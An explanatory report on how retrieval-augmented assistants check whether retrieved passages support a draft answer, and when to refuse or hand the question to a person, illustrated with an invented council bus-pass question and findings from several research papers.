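# Evidence checks in retrieval-augmented assistants: refusing and handing over when the sources do not support an answer

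## How an assistant answers from retrieved documents, and where the evidence check sits

A retrieval-augmented assistant answers questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write a reply from the passages found. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies and public bodies use these assistants to answer questions about their own products, rules and services; GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is one example. An operator can update the assistant's information by replacing documents, without retraining the model, and users can look up the passages behind an answer.

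A language model can produce a fluent answer even when the retrieved passages don't contain one. An evidence check guards against this. A grader, either a model or a fixed rule, scores how well the passages support the answer, and a gate releases or withholds the answer based on the score. If the gate withholds it, the assistant can tell the user that it lacks the evidence to answer, and can pass the question to a person.

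### From documents to a draft answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched a copy of Wikipedia split into about 21 million pieces of 100 words each. One neural network turned each piece into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a second did the same for each question. The networks were trained so that a question's vector scored highly against the vectors of pieces likely to hold its answer. The system retrieved the few highest-scoring pieces, five or ten during training, and a language model took the question and those pieces as input and wrote the answer.

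Later systems keep that outline and add steps. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built one to resemble those used in industry. Software splits the documents into passages, and a vector search fetches candidates. A model called the reranker then compares each candidate with the question and reorders the list. Only the top passages go to the language model, which writes a draft answer that the user does not yet see.

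Here is an invented example. A council's assistant receives the question "I am 58 and disabled. Is my bus pass free before 9:30?" The search returns three passages from the council's website:

- Passage 1: Disabled residents of any age get a free bus pass.
- Passage 2: The older person's bus pass is valid only after 9:30.
- Passage 3: The application page for bus passes.

The draft answer is "Yes, your pass is free at any time."

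All three passages are on topic, but none includes the hours of the disabled person's pass. The draft may be true, since a council could well let disabled residents travel free all day, but these passages don't support it. The model may have written as if no limit applied because disabled residents get the pass under passage 1 and the 9:30 limit in passage 2 is for a different pass.

### Why retrieval does not prevent wrong answers

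The search may have missed the evidence. For example, the council may publish the hours of the disabled person's pass on a page that the search did not return. Such misses can begin when documents are split into passages. In one case from Leung and colleagues, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The collection held the answer, but the split had left a passage that referred only to "the country", and the search scored it as barely relevant. A reranker can also push the needed passage below the cut-off. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a separate category for evidence that never reaches the final text given to the model. Some assistants now write their own search queries, which can also be wrong. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a sound query that fails to fetch the evidence from a query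 aimed at the wrong thing, such as the wrong person or company.

The collection may also lack the answer, in which case better search will not help. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorts 200 errors from four question-answering benchmarks by cause. Search failures, mainly caused by information missing from the collection, made up 32.5% of the errors. In another 31%, the model had the right evidence but still wrote a flawed answer.

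Models also make claims that their passages don't support. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the pipeline that Leung and colleagues built answered that the company had raised nothing. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fund-raising, so the pipeline had presented missing information as a fact. The bus-pass draft makes much the same mistake. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) cites RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of 17,790 responses from six models, in which 43.1% contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement without basis in the source material. Newer models have long since replaced those six, so the figure is not a guide to current rates.

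The fullest breakdown of errors by stage also comes from Leung and colleagues. On 3,108 English questions in fields such as finance, law and medicine, about 27% of the answers were wrong. An automatic classifier traced 30% of the errors to splitting, 32% to search, 7% to reranking and 33% to writing. These shares are uncertain, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on only 58% of the errors that both had labelled, and the annotators blamed search more often (161 of 377 errors, against 93 for writing). The group then improved the splitting and passed more passages to the model. This reduced total errors from 832 to 534, but not the errors that the classifier attributed to writing, which rose from 272 to 288.

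Relevant passages can make wrong answers more frequent when they don't contain enough information to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is would be highly relevant but would not answer the question. Gemma, a small Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that the added text raises the model's confidence, so it declines less often.

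An assistant can also answer correctly when its sources don't contain the answer. On one test set, the system of Lewis and colleagues got 11.8% of such questions right because the model had learned the facts in training. This is useful in a quiz but a problem for a council, since nobody can tell from the passages which of the unsupported answers are correct.

### Checks on the question, the passages and the draft

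An operator can check the question when it arrives, the retrieved passages before the model writes, or the draft afterwards. Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search*, use all three checks in an assistant that answers from the National Bank of Egypt's public webpages. Their software first classifies the question by banking service. After the search, it computes a confidence score from the ranking scores and how well the passages fit that service. It stops if the score is below 0.42 or if the top passage belongs to a different service from the question. If it continues, a model then checks whether the passages support the draft's factual claims.

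A check on the question takes little computation and can catch requests that the assistant should not attempt. It cannot assess the evidence because it runs before the search. It would rightly allow the bus-pass question, since a council's assistant is meant to answer such questions.

Rashtchian and Juan recommend checking the passages for sufficiency, meaning whether they contain enough to answer the question, regardless of the draft. The bus-pass passages should fail this check because the hours are missing, and the operator would save the cost of generating a draft. A cruder version judges each passage separately and drops those that do not help. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) warns that this can leave the model without the evidence it needs when an answer depends on several passages together.

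The draft can also be wrong even when the passages pass the check. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time answered an appreciable share of questions wrongly even with sufficient passages. Passages that fail the check can still support a partial answer. The bus-pass passages are insufficient for the full question, but they support a more modest reply: "You can get a free pass, but I cannot confirm the hours." A gate that stops the assistant before it writes a draft rules out that reply.

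The rest of this report focuses mainly on the check on the draft, because it is the only check that tests the words the user would read. The grader compares the draft's claims (its individual checkable statements) with the retrieved passages. The draft is supported if the passages, read together, establish what it says, though some cases are hard to judge by this definition. The grader can score the draft in several ways. In the bus-pass draft, the passages don't support the words "at any time".

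*SoK* (2026), a survey of assistants that direct their own searches, reports that this check roughly doubles generation time, because the whole draft must exist before checking can begin. The survey also notes that checking cannot correct a claim when the correct information is missing from the collection. That limit matters less for an assistant that is allowed to refuse, because the grader can find that no passage gives the hours of the disabled person's pass without having the correct hours. A more worrying failure listed in the survey is that a draft may cite irrelevant passages to satisfy a demand for citations, so a citation proves little until it is checked.

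### Earlier systems

Before these assistants existed, researchers were already scoring systems on when they declined to answer. For the reading test SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs could not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. One question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which appears in the same paragraph. Systems estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained above a tuned threshold. The best system scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained the model that writes the answer to judge the evidence as well. The model decided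 when to search, and marked whether each passage was relevant and whether each sentence it wrote had full, partial or no support. These marks helped to choose among candidate sentences, and an operator could give support more weight or discard unsupported candidates. Self-RAG had no step for refusing a question or handing it over.

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) added a small separate grader that scores passages for relevance before the assistant writes an answer. If at least one passage scores high, the system keeps the passages and trims them. If all score low, it discards them and searches the web. For scores in between, it does both. With one Llama 2 model, this raised accuracy on a set of questions about obscure subjects from 50.5% to 54.9%. Low scores led to a web search, never to a refusal. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis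 of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) examined what drives the grader's scores in only nine cases and concluded that it mostly matches names between question and passage. On 40 questions about religion, the grader approved the passages more often than not, but 5% of the answers were right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents both designs.

### What the gate can do with a draft

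Once the grader has scored a draft, the gate compares the score with a threshold, the lowest score at which it will let an answer out. It has four possible outcomes:

- Release the draft to the user.
- Search again or rewrite, and then check the new draft.
- Refuse, which means withholding the draft because the evidence is inadequate. Declining a harmful or out-of-scope request is a different matter.
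- Hand the question over to a person who will deal with it. Printing a phone number does not count.

Searching again can repair some failures. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, the grader computes the share of a section's claims that have support. The section passes if the share is 0.8 or above. Otherwise, the failed claims become new search queries and a model revises the text, for up to three rounds. A section with ten claims can therefore pass with two unsupported, which may be tolerable in a long report but is not in a one-line answer about a bus pass.

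Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, measured the gain from a second round on 24 questions about five long public documents, such as the EU's data protection regulation. The added step splits the question into parts, searches for any that the draft leaves out, and rewrites the draft. Average quality, as marked by another model, rose from 3.60 to 4.31 out of 5, while no combination of search improvements alone got past 4.11. The average wait rose from 78 to 169 seconds. Marks for accuracy also rose, from 3.77 to 4.19, which is encouraging for second rounds in general. But the step tests whether an answer is complete, and a complete answer can still be partly made up. The study did not measure how many unsupported claims second rounds remove.

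Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to pass an unsupported draft. Suppose the collection cannot answer a question, so every draft lacks support, and the grader wrongly passes each draft with probability *m*. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* drafts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. With *m* at 10% and three drafts, that is about 27%. Real mistakes will not be independent, and a grader that rejects one bad draft may well reject the next for the same reason. Still, it is sensible to limit the number of rounds. Rayyan and colleagues allow one stricter rewrite, and their system abstains if that also fails. In their small trial of 26 questions, it declined all four that it should have declined. The model that wrote the other 22 answers also judged them, rating 16 as supported, five as partly supported and one as unsupported.

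For the bus pass, it is worth searching once more, because the hours may be on a page the first search missed. If the second search doesn't find them, the gate should block the draft. The user still needs to know whether to get on the 8:45 bus, and someone in the council's travel team can find out.

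## What it means for a passage to support an answer

The gate should block the bus-pass draft because the passages don't support it. Passages support a draft if they back up its claims, and they are sufficient if they contain enough information to answer the question. Support and sufficiency are easy to confuse with relevance and truth. A passage is relevant if it is on the same topic as the question, and a draft is true if its claims are correct, whatever the passages contain.

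A few changes to the bus-pass example show how the four properties differ. Suppose the disabled person's pass really is valid all day, and the first search missed a council page (passage 4) that reads, "The disabled person's pass is valid at all times." The passages in every row below are relevant, but the other three properties vary.

| Passages found | Draft | Sufficient? | Supported? | True? |
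|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | "Yes, your pass is free at any time." | No | No | Yes |
| 1 to 3 | "You can get a free pass, but I cannot confirm the hours." | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | "No, you must wait until 9:30." | Yes | No | No |
| 1 to 4, after the council has brought in a 9:30 limit without updating its page | "Yes, your pass is free at any time." | Yes | Yes | No |

The gate would release the draft in the last row because an evidence check compares drafts with the council's pages and not with its actual rules.

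### Relevance and sufficiency

Search software usually scores each passage separately for relevance, but sufficiency depends on what the passages contain together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, take this distinction from legal scholarship. An exhibit is relevant if it bears on a disputed fact, and the evidence as a whole is sufficient if a reasonable person could reach the finding from it. In one of their cases, a user asks how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. The search found the record of the February 5 order and other records about photography, but not the record of the February 10 arrival. The records were relevant, but nobody could have worked out the five-day wait from them, and the assistant replied with something about selling an old tripod.

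A search returns its best matches even when the collection lacks the answer, as Chen, Hua and Xiao point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026). They also tested how well a crude measure of relevance, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage, indicates whether the passage contains enough to answer the question. On SQuAD 2.0, the measure scored 0.993 out of 1 at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones. It scored 0.573 at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones that crowdworkers had written to fit each passage, where guessing would score 0.5.

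Joren and colleagues define retrieved passages *C* as sufficient context for a question *Q* if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q*, given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* could be an answer to that question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can be used in a live assistant, which has no answer key. Passages can therefore be sufficient and still be wrong. Passage 4 makes the bus-pass passages sufficient whether or not the page is up to date.

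### Support and entailment

Language researchers have long studied a relation close to support, called entailment. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the standard definition, which is that one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. A test for entailment checks whether a particular answer, *A*, is the answer to *Q* given *C*, while a test for sufficiency checks only whether some answer exists. If the passages entail a full answer, they are sufficient, but sufficient passages don't entail every answer that a model might write. For example, the passages are sufficient when they include passage 4, but they do not entail "No, you must wait until 9:30."

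*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that people can apply without training in logic. A statement *s* passes for a source *P* if a reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The reader must first work out what the statement means in its conversation. For example, "He was 25 years old" might mean that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. The test deliberately does not check whether the statement is true, and Rashkin and colleagues recommend that operators judge the quality of the source separately.

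In the bus-pass draft, "your pass" means the pass that a disabled 58-year-old can get. The statement "According to passage 1, that pass is free" is true, but "According to this passage, that pass is free at any time" is not true of any of the passages. Passage 2 is relevant, but it neither supports nor contradicts the draft because it is about the older person's pass.

### Supported, refuted or insufficient

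A grader that finds no support can also record why, using labels from fact-checking research. For the dataset described in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering many of them. Each claim received one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. The guidelines required strong evidence for "refuted". For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators were to label that claim "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

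*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) applies the same labels to draft answers. A draft is supported if the passages entail its central factual content, and refuted if they contradict at least one central claim. Any other draft is insufficient, including one for which the passages give only partial evidence or are merely on topic. Only a supported draft may go to the user. Given passages 1 to 3, the draft "Your pass is free at any time" is insufficient. Passage 1 refutes the draft "Disabled people under 60 cannot get a free pass".

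Both drafts lead to a refusal if nothing changes, but they need different repairs. When the passages refute a draft, they already contain the evidence, and the model should rewrite the draft to match it. *VeriFin* (2026) applies this to financial claims, using figures from company filings. Its checker identifies the filed values and the arithmetic that conflict with the answer, the model revises the answer, and the checker tests it again.

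When the evidence is insufficient, the assistant should look for the missing fact. In *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a small model describes the missing fact in a structured form, and the software turns that description into the next search query. For a question about the country where the director of *Home Alone* was born, the first search may find the director's name but not his birthplace, so the second search looks for the birthplace. For the bus pass, the missing fact would be the hours when the disabled person's pass is valid. The model could also delete "at any time" from the answer.

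Another search won't correct an error if the model already has the decisive passage but has misread it, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). In one of their tests, a fact-checking system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. They kept the collections tiny so that the evidence would be easy to find, and a real collection would produce more genuine gaps. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that every "insufficient" label means a missing passage.

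### Hard cases

Some answers need the combined support of two passages. One FEVER claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page puts the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the country's most populous. Only the two pages together support the claim. About 17% of FEVER's claims need several sentences in this way, and a grader that looks for one decisive passage would reject them. The link must be in the text, though. In an example from Joren and colleagues, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. Adding that Bob's mother is Alice and that Alice had all her children in New York would be enough.

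Readers inevitably bring some knowledge of their own. The entailment guidelines allow common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. Rashkin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a source gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To accept that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader must add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy. The bus-pass draft also needs a small assumption, because passage 1 covers disabled *residents* and the user never mentions living in the area. A sensible rule for a council is to allow arithmetic and facts that nobody would dispute, but no assumptions about the council's own rules. A grader may assume that 8:45 comes before 9:30, but not that councils usually let disabled residents travel all day, because the user wants to know what this council does.

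An ambiguous question can have more than one right answer. Suppose the user had asked "Is my bus pass free before 9:30?" without mentioning a disability. Joren and colleagues count passages as sufficient if they separate the possible meanings and answer the question as the user intended it. Passages 2 and 4 do that for the two passes. But a plain "Yes" would still lack support, because it is true for only one of them. The passages do support "Yes with a disabled person's pass, no with an older person's pass", and the assistant could also ask which pass the user has.

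Passages that seem to disagree may be answering different interpretations of an ambiguous question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces a test set that combines such questions with planted misinformation, because an assistant should keep several valid answers but discard false ones.

Sometimes the sources really do contradict each other. For example, one council page might say the disabled person's pass is valid all day, while another limits the same pass to after 9:30. A grader that looks for any matching passage would approve both "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the pass is valid before 9:30. Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient, and Qiu and colleagues do the same when the evidence leaves the conflict unresolved. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real-world claims, adds a fourth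 label that covers conflicting evidence. A separate label would help the council because rewriting the draft won't resolve the contradiction, and someone may have to correct a page. In the meantime, the assistant could tell the user that the council's pages give conflicting hours, since the passages support that statement.

The AVeriTeC label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context, such as a general rule given without its exception. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) describes answers about privacy policies that look complete but omit details such as the conditions under which a company shares data. Suppose passage 4 added "except on night buses". The draft "Yes, you can travel free before 9:30" would then mislead someone travelling at 3 a.m., though not someone catching the 8:45. The grader should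 therefore check whether a draft omits a condition that could change the answer for this user. If the condition is on a page that the search missed, the draft will still pass, because the retrieved passages do support it.

To justify the answer "no such scheme exists", the sources must do more than fail to mention the scheme. Suppose a user asks whether the council offers a free bus pass for carers, and the search returns only passages about other passes. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a "no" is justified. It requires the evidence to be complete for the scope it covers, *S(E)*, and the scope of the question, *S(q)*, to fall within that scope, written *S(q)* ⊆ *S(E)*. A full list of the council's bus passes that doesn't mention carers would justify a "no", but a full list of passes for older people would not, because its scope is too narrow. A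 handful of search results is not a complete list, so the right label in the carer's case is "insufficient".

Some researchers use a looser rule. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a claim as refuted if a thorough search of the collection finds nothing to substantiate it. That may be reasonable for scientific consensus, which ought to leave plenty of written evidence. At a council, the same rule could lead an assistant to wrongly tell a carer that they have no entitlement because its search found nothing.

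The last hard case is a correct answer that comes from the model's training and isn't in the passages. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a test question about whether Alice, with a taxable income of $97,407, owes $24,056 under a section of US tax law. The text supplied with the question stops just before the tax rates, but the answer key still marks the amount as following from it. The amount is correct under the full statute, which sets the tax at $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400. A model that learned the rates in training could therefore answer correctly, which is fine if the test permits outside knowledge, but the right label is "insufficient" if the test is about what the supplied text establishes.

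A model may also answer from memory when a passage does contain the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model already has its answer and then finds a passage to cite for it. They found this in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. They argue that such citations invite misplaced trust because they misrepresent how the model reached its answer. This matters less for the gate, because a user can check the claim against the passage regardless of where the model got it. If the council later changes the hours and updates its page, the model might keep writing the old ones from memory, but the draft would no longer match the page and a working grader should catch it.

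### Why release only supported answers?

The case for a strict rule rests on four premises:

1. People act on what a public body tells them, and many cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.
2. The wording of a draft doesn't reveal whether the model took a claim from the passages, remembered it or made it up.
3. The operator can compare the draft with the passages before release, and anyone can repeat the comparison later.
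4. A wrong answer costs the user more than a refusal that leads to someone who can help.

If all four premises hold, the assistant should release only drafts that the passages support. The premise about consequences is the most open to challenge, because it depends on what is at stake and on whether someone takes over the question after a refusal. If no one does, the user may turn to an old forum post, which could be worse than the draft.

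The main objection is that the rule discards correct answers. Joren and colleagues call it "heavy-handed" to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, since leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They prefer to combine sufficiency with the model's own estimate of whether it is right. The objection applies equally to a rule about support. If the disabled person's pass is valid all day, the gate withholds a true answer and the user may wait needlessly for a later bus. However, some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Joren and colleagues note that a guess at a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right, and the bus-pass question is a yes/no question.

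The usual reply is that a public body must be able to show its source. If the user boards the 8:45, has to pay the fare and complains, the council needs to point to the page behind the assistant's answer. It can't do that if the answer came from the model's memory, however reliable that memory usually is. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *PAGE-RAG* that answering more questions is no improvement if the extra answers lack evidence. Their system refused all 24 questions that its documents could not answer. Without the rule tying answers to evidence, it refused only four of them, yet its apparent accuracy rose. The test is small, but it shows how an operator who counts only correct answers could prefer the version that makes things up.

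This reply doesn't show that unsupported answers are usually wrong, and it is weak when nobody would ask for a source. A council could reasonably let its assistant explain the word "concessionary" from general knowledge. The reply is much more convincing for facts that the council itself decides, such as the hours when a bus pass is valid. The council can also publish those facts, and the same draft would then pass the check.

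## How a grader scores support

Graders that reuse the scores from the search take the least computation. A small entailment model takes more because it processes each claim alongside each passage, and a large language model used as a judge takes more still. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell ready-made checks.

### Search scores

The search has already scored each passage for similarity to the question, so an operator can add a check with almost no extra computation by having the assistant refuse whenever the best score falls below a fixed minimum. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building these assistants, filter passages by a minimum score.

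These scores measure how relevant passages are, not whether they contain enough to support an answer. In the bus-pass example, passage 2 might well score highest because it mentions both a bus pass and 9:30. *The Magnitude Mirage* tested how well the top score separates successful searches from failed ones when questions need reasoning. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was only 0.583 for the top score and 0.724 for the gap between scores.

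An operator can also measure the similarity between the draft and the passages. This tends to miss small errors, because changing "after 9:30" to "at any time" may barely change the draft's vector. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested such checks with thresholds meant to catch most made-up answers. They caught 94% of artificial errors without flagging any sound answers, but on three collections of more realistic errors they flagged 100%, 88% and 50% of the sound answers. A gate that relied on them would refuse far too often.

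The pattern of scores across the whole list of passages is more informative than any one score. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) combines up to nine features to estimate the chance that the search found every passage the question needs. The features include the best score, its lead over the runner-up, the mean of the top three and the number of words in the question. The estimate is *s* = σ(*w* · *φ* + *b*), where *φ* is the list of features, *w* is a list of weights learned from earlier searches, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

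Bacellar tested this on 514 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions each require a chain of two to four facts. The search missed at least one needed passage for 39.5% of them. This miss rate was 24.9% among the 70% of questions with the highest scores and 20.6% among the top half. A low score can trigger a search that uses more compute instead of a refusal. One such extra pass fixed 27 of the 203 failed searches.

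Those figures come from a pipeline in which a language model had already judged the passages. With plain vector search, 62.1% of the searches were incomplete. The score's average accuracy was still 19 points higher than a random ranking's, compared with 21 points before, but the random ranking's accuracy was much lower.

The failure rate that Bacellar calls the "confident-wrong-answer rate" counts incomplete searches, not wrong answers. On MuSiQue, question length was the most useful feature, because longer questions tend to need more facts. On a council's website, using length this way could penalise users who make the bus-pass question clearer by adding details such as "I am 58 and disabled".

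### A gate with hand-set weights

An operator can choose the weights instead of learning them from data. Rayyan and colleagues did this for their banking assistant, which computes a confidence score from six signals before it writes anything. The table shows their weights, with invented signal values for the bus-pass question.

| Signal | Weight | Bus-pass value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
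| Confidence about which service the question concerns | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Score of the top passage | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Mean score of the top passages (up to five) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Match between the passages and the expected category | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| Agreement among the scores | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| Variety of sources | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.780 |

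If the question is clearly about one service and the passages are about another, the software multiplies the total by 0.55. The final score is 75% of the total plus 25% of a separate keyword score. With a keyword score of 0.80, the bus-pass question would get 0.785, above the cut-off of 0.42.

The passages still don't give the hours of the disabled person's pass. None of the six signals depends on whether the passages contain a particular fact, so the score can reveal that a search went to the wrong part of the website but not that a detail is missing. Rayyan and colleagues also point out that the score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.42 does not mean the answer has a 42% chance of being right.

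The later check on the draft must catch the missing detail, and it allows one stricter rewrite before a refusal. In the trial, 18 of 26 questions met the strict standard, which required the right decision to answer or refuse, a supported answer where one was due, and a correct citation. The trial can't show how the gate would perform on new questions, because 22 of the 26 had been used to shape its rules. No person checked whether the answers were correct. The four correct refusals are weak evidence, because a gate that let through half the questions it should refuse would still refuse all four about 6% of the time. In a larger test of the search stage, the gate refused six of 220 questions, but nobody checked whether those refusals were right.

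### Entailment models

An entailment model processes one claim and one passage together and returns the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither, which add up to 1. A vector search compresses the question and the passage separately before comparing them, whereas an entailment model can compare individual words. It can therefore learn that "valid only after 9:30" conflicts with "valid at any time", even though the two phrases are about the same thing.

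*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) traces these graders to SummaC and TRUE, two projects from 2022. It notes that later work on MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, showed that such models can approach the performance of much larger judges. The grader compares each claim with each passage, so the computation grows with the length of the answer and the number of passages. Two claims and three passages require six comparisons, while ten claims and ten passages require 100.

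Graders usually fail because they read passages one at a time. If a claim needs evidence from two pages together, like the FEVER claim about the Rodney King riots, the model could reasonably answer "neither" for each page.

### Splitting an answer and combining the scores

The bus-pass draft, "Yes, your pass is free at any time", makes two claims in one sentence. A grader that scores the whole sentence can't show which part lacks support. Splitting the draft into claims solves this if each claim makes sense alone. "At any time" is too short to check, so a good splitter, which may be a language model, would write "The pass for a disabled 58-year-old is free" and "That pass is free at any time of day".

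Suppose an entailment model gives these claims the following support scores, and the gate's threshold is 0.5.

| Claim | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "free" | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 2. "at any time" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The gate needs one number for the whole draft, and the decision depends on how the grader combines the six scores:

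- **The highest score overall** is 0.96, so the gate wrongly releases the draft. The strong evidence that the pass is free hides the lack of evidence about the hours.
- **The highest score for each claim, then the lowest of these,** is 0.20, so the gate correctly withholds the draft.
- **The average across passages** is 0.37 for claim 1 and 0.13 for claim 2. The gate withholds the draft, but it would also withhold claim 1 on its own, although passage 1 plainly supports it. The two irrelevant passages drag the average down.
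- **The average of the highest scores** is (0.96 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.58, so the gate wrongly releases the draft.

The most sensible of these rules scores each claim by the passage that supports it best, then scores the draft by its worst-supported claim. The draft's score is min<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>, where *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the support that passage *i* gives to claim *j*. This fits the idea that every claim needs support but one good passage is enough.

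The rule has three weaknesses. It rejects claims that need two passages together. It also ignores contradictions. If one council page strongly supports a claim and another strongly refutes it, the highest support score is still high. Finally, it blocks too many long answers, because one low score blocks the whole answer. If the grader wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will block about 40% of fully supported answers with ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

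### SURE-RAG

SURE-RAG, the system from Qiu and colleagues that labels drafts as supported, refuted or insufficient, replaces these simple rules with a learned one. It works as follows:

1. Split the answer into claims. A short answer usually counts as one claim.
2. For each claim and passage, use an entailment model to estimate the probabilities of support, refutation and neither.
3. Summarise all these probabilities in four groups of features.
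4. Feed the features to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives a probability for each of the three labels.
5. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of "supported".
6. Release the answer only if "supported" is the most likely label and the final score reaches the threshold.

The four groups of features are:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Claim coverage | Whether the passages cover the central claims |
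| Relation strength | The strongest support, the strongest refutation and the average probability of "neither" |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the entailment model is, and whether the passages disagree or conflict |
| Retrieval | How unsure the search was (optional) |

The final score is *s* = *P*(supported) − *βu*. The penalty *u* rises when the probabilities are spread out, when passages disagree, and when the passages don't cover some claims. It can also include uncertainty in the search. The weight *β* sets how much the penalty lowers the score, and Qiu and colleagues tune it on separate data. If *P*(supported) is 0.70, *u* is 0.50 and *β* is 0.4, the score is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A gate with a threshold of 0.6 would withhold this answer, though it would pass if scored on *P*(supported) alone.

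Qiu and colleagues built a test set of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one passage. Some examples had all the evidence. In others, they removed a necessary fact, swapped in passages that were on topic but inadequate, left only irrelevant passages, or changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. The table gives each grader's macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. A perfect grader scores 1.

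| Grader | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, highest score over passages | 0.595 |
| Word overlap only | 0.610 |
| Entailment model, average over passages | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 examples) | 0.728 |
| One model reading all the passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |
| SURE-RAG with calibrated scores | 0.908 |

Taking the highest score did worse than counting shared words. In training, each necessary fact counted as support, even when it could not establish the answer alone. An example with one fact missing still contains a passage with strong support, so its highest score stays high. SURE-RAG did much better. When Qiu and colleagues removed a necessary fact and kept the question and answer the same, the probability of "supported" fell every time, by 0.42 on average.

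These results don't show that all four groups of features are useful. Removing the search information lowered the score from 0.895 to 0.837, but removing claim coverage or conflict made almost no difference, and removing disagreement raised it slightly. Each test answer contained only one claim, so claim coverage could add little information. SURE-RAG may work well on drafts with two claims, like the one about the bus pass, but this test can't establish that. The model that read all the passages together has a simpler design and scored almost as well as SURE-RAG, although its verdicts are harder to audit.

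Programs can also use shortcuts to score well on test sets made by removing evidence. In a pilot with scientific claims, a program that used only length outscored SURE-RAG. Qiu and colleagues therefore checked for similar shortcuts in the main test. The best one scored about two-thirds as high as SURE-RAG.

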